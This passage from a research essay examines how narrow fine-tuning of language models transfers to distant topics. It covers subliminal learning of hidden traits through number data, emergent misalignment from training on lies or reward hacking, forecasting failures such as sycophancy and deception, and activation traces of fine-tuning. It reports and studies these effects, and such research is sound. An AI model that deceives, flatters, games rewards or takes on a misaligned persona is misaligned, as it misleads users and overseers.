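This cannot be negative, and it is zero only if moving along the trait's gradient leaves the number outputs unchanged. If the student started from a different original model than the teacher, their outputs would differ for many reasons unrelated to the trait, and the guarantee would not hold. The calculation does not strictly cover the animal experiments, where a system prompt gave the teacher its preference. It also does not explain why the effect disappears when all the parameters are trained, because it does not assume an adapter.

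### Can the reply fail?

These explanations may well be right, but a measure of distance chosen after seeing the transfer can't be proved wrong by it. Before the experiment, someone who saw the list of archaic bird names might have expected the model to use obsolete fish names, Latin or a naturalist's prose style. Each is related to the bird names in a reasonable way. "Shared era" stands out because the fine-tuned model mentioned the telegraph.

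An axis that appears to predict transfer is easy to find by chance. Five test topics with different amounts of transfer can be ordered in 120 ways, so an irrelevant axis has a 1 in 120 chance of ordering them perfectly. Someone who tries 100 axes that are unrelated to each other has a 57% chance of finding at least one perfect fit. Activation distances at neighbouring layers are closely related, so they provide fewer independent tries, but there are almost unlimited ways to describe what two subjects have in common.

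A fair test therefore needs one measure of semantic distance, chosen in advance. It should place the telegraph close to old bird names and a reversed question far from the fact it reverses.

The bird-name result has not had such a test. Betley, Cocola and colleagues call their explanation post hoc and doubt that a general predictive theory will be easy to find. They did base the German-city dataset on a similar idea, so its result is an informal success for "shared era", but one success is little evidence of how often such guesses fail. For the Israeli dishes, they compared the model's internal features before and after fine-tuning. Features related to Israel in general had become more active, while those for Israeli food had not. This fits the reply, but the comparison requires the trained model, so it could not have forecast the result.

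Woodruff came closer to making a real prediction. Models that had become misaligned through training on medical disinformation, lies or reward hacking all tended to prefer unpopular aesthetics. He guessed from this that training on such preferences would cause misalignment, and it did. But his guess covered only one link, used no measure of distance, and required models that were already misaligned. Transfer in one direction is also generally an unreliable guide to transfer in the other, as Hunter and colleagues found for supervised fine-tuning.

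Among these cases, subliminal learning has the clearest test of a distance inside the model. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers gave a teacher model a favourite digit and excluded that digit from what the student model learned. A language model has an output vector for every token, and 36 of the 40 vectors closest to the favourite digit's belonged to other numbers. Training on those numbers can therefore raise the digit's probability too. The researchers report that they can predict this leakage from the geometry before the student trains. When the student learned from number sequences in the standard way, the same overlap contributed to the transfer but was not the dominant cause.

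The reversal curse does have a rule fixed in advance: models retrieve a fact in the order they learned it. This rule has predicted failures in new models and on new facts, but it is based on word order rather than semantic distance.

In other cases, the effects of fine-tuning can be predicted before training without measuring distance from the training topic. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and recorded whether each of 16 failures, such as sycophancy or deception, became clearly more common. They then made forecasts for models and datasets they had held back. Given one case where a failure became clearly more common and one where it did not, their method assigned the first a higher probability 80% of the time. Leading language models asked directly for a forecast scored between 48% and 65%, where guessing would score 50%.

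The method has a language model read the dataset and rate how coherently it pushes towards each failure. The forecast for any one failure depends almost entirely on the highest rating, even if that rating is for a different failure, so a dataset that pushes hard towards flattery also raises the forecast for deception. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a broad misaligned persona, which matters more than whether the topics match. Their harmful datasets contain examples written to show some failure, sometimes mixed with ordinary data. The forecasts may not extend to datasets of old bird names or lists of numbers, which contain no bad behaviour to rate.

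### Whether narrow training exaggerates far transfer

All 208 bird examples involve the same task, whereas companies usually train their models on a broad mixture of tasks. Far transfer could be partly due to this uniformity.

Minder and colleagues, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), provide the main evidence. They examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, including models with false beliefs, emergently misaligned ones and a subliminal lover of cats. They ran each model and its original on the openings of 10,000 unrelated texts, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five token positions:

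$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[h_j^{\text{after}}(x_i)-h_j^{\text{before}}(x_i)\bigr]$$

Here h_j(x_i) is the activation vector at position j of text i. Translating this average into words revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, although the average should be close to zero or uninformative if fine-tuning affected only that subject. The words included "culinary" for a model trained on false facts about baking, and "cat" and "kitty" for the model fine-tuned on a love of cats. A language model with access to these results identified the specific details of the training over 30 times better than one that could only prompt the fine-tuned model.

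An average shift of this kind affects every input, however distant. If transfer at four increasing distances would otherwise be 50, 25, 10 and 4%, a shift that adds 10 points everywhere raises the measured rates to 60, 35, 20 and 14%. The shift then accounts for a sixth of the transfer at the nearest distance and more than two-thirds at the farthest.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift in activations comes from overfitting to a concept that all the training examples share. When they removed the shift, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing unrelated data into the training largely removed the traces of fine-tuning from the activations, although it sometimes made the intended lesson harder to learn. Because the traces were measured in activations, their removal doesn't establish how much of the far transfer in behaviour would also disappear.

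*Narrow finetuning is different* reports informally that models with an implanted false fact brought it up in only loosely related situations. After one of the researchers added generic data to the training documents, the new models still treated the fact as true, but it seemed less salient. The post also argues that narrow training can make learning more fragile, so that it generalises less well to related tasks. If both effects are real, narrow finetuning experiments overstate transfer to distant contexts and understate it to closely related ones, so transfer would appear to decline less with distance than it does.

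Varied training data does not always prevent far transfer. In one experiment by Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 97% of the training examples were ordinary, well-behaved answers, yet the other 3% still changed the model's whole persona. The ordinary data confined this change to prompts in the distinctive format that marked those examples, but did not confine it to their topic.

Narrow training also happens in practice, because customers sometimes fine-tune commercial models on their own small datasets. As a commenter on *Narrow finetuning is different* objected, companies' later training stages are also much narrower than pretraining, though researchers' datasets are usually narrower still. The goblin references in OpenAI's models spread beyond their intended personality during the training of a commercial product.

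The objection is weaker for the reversal curse. Training on paraphrases and a larger dataset did not help Berglund and colleagues' models, and GPT-4 had trouble naming the children of real people even though it was pretrained on a huge variety of text.
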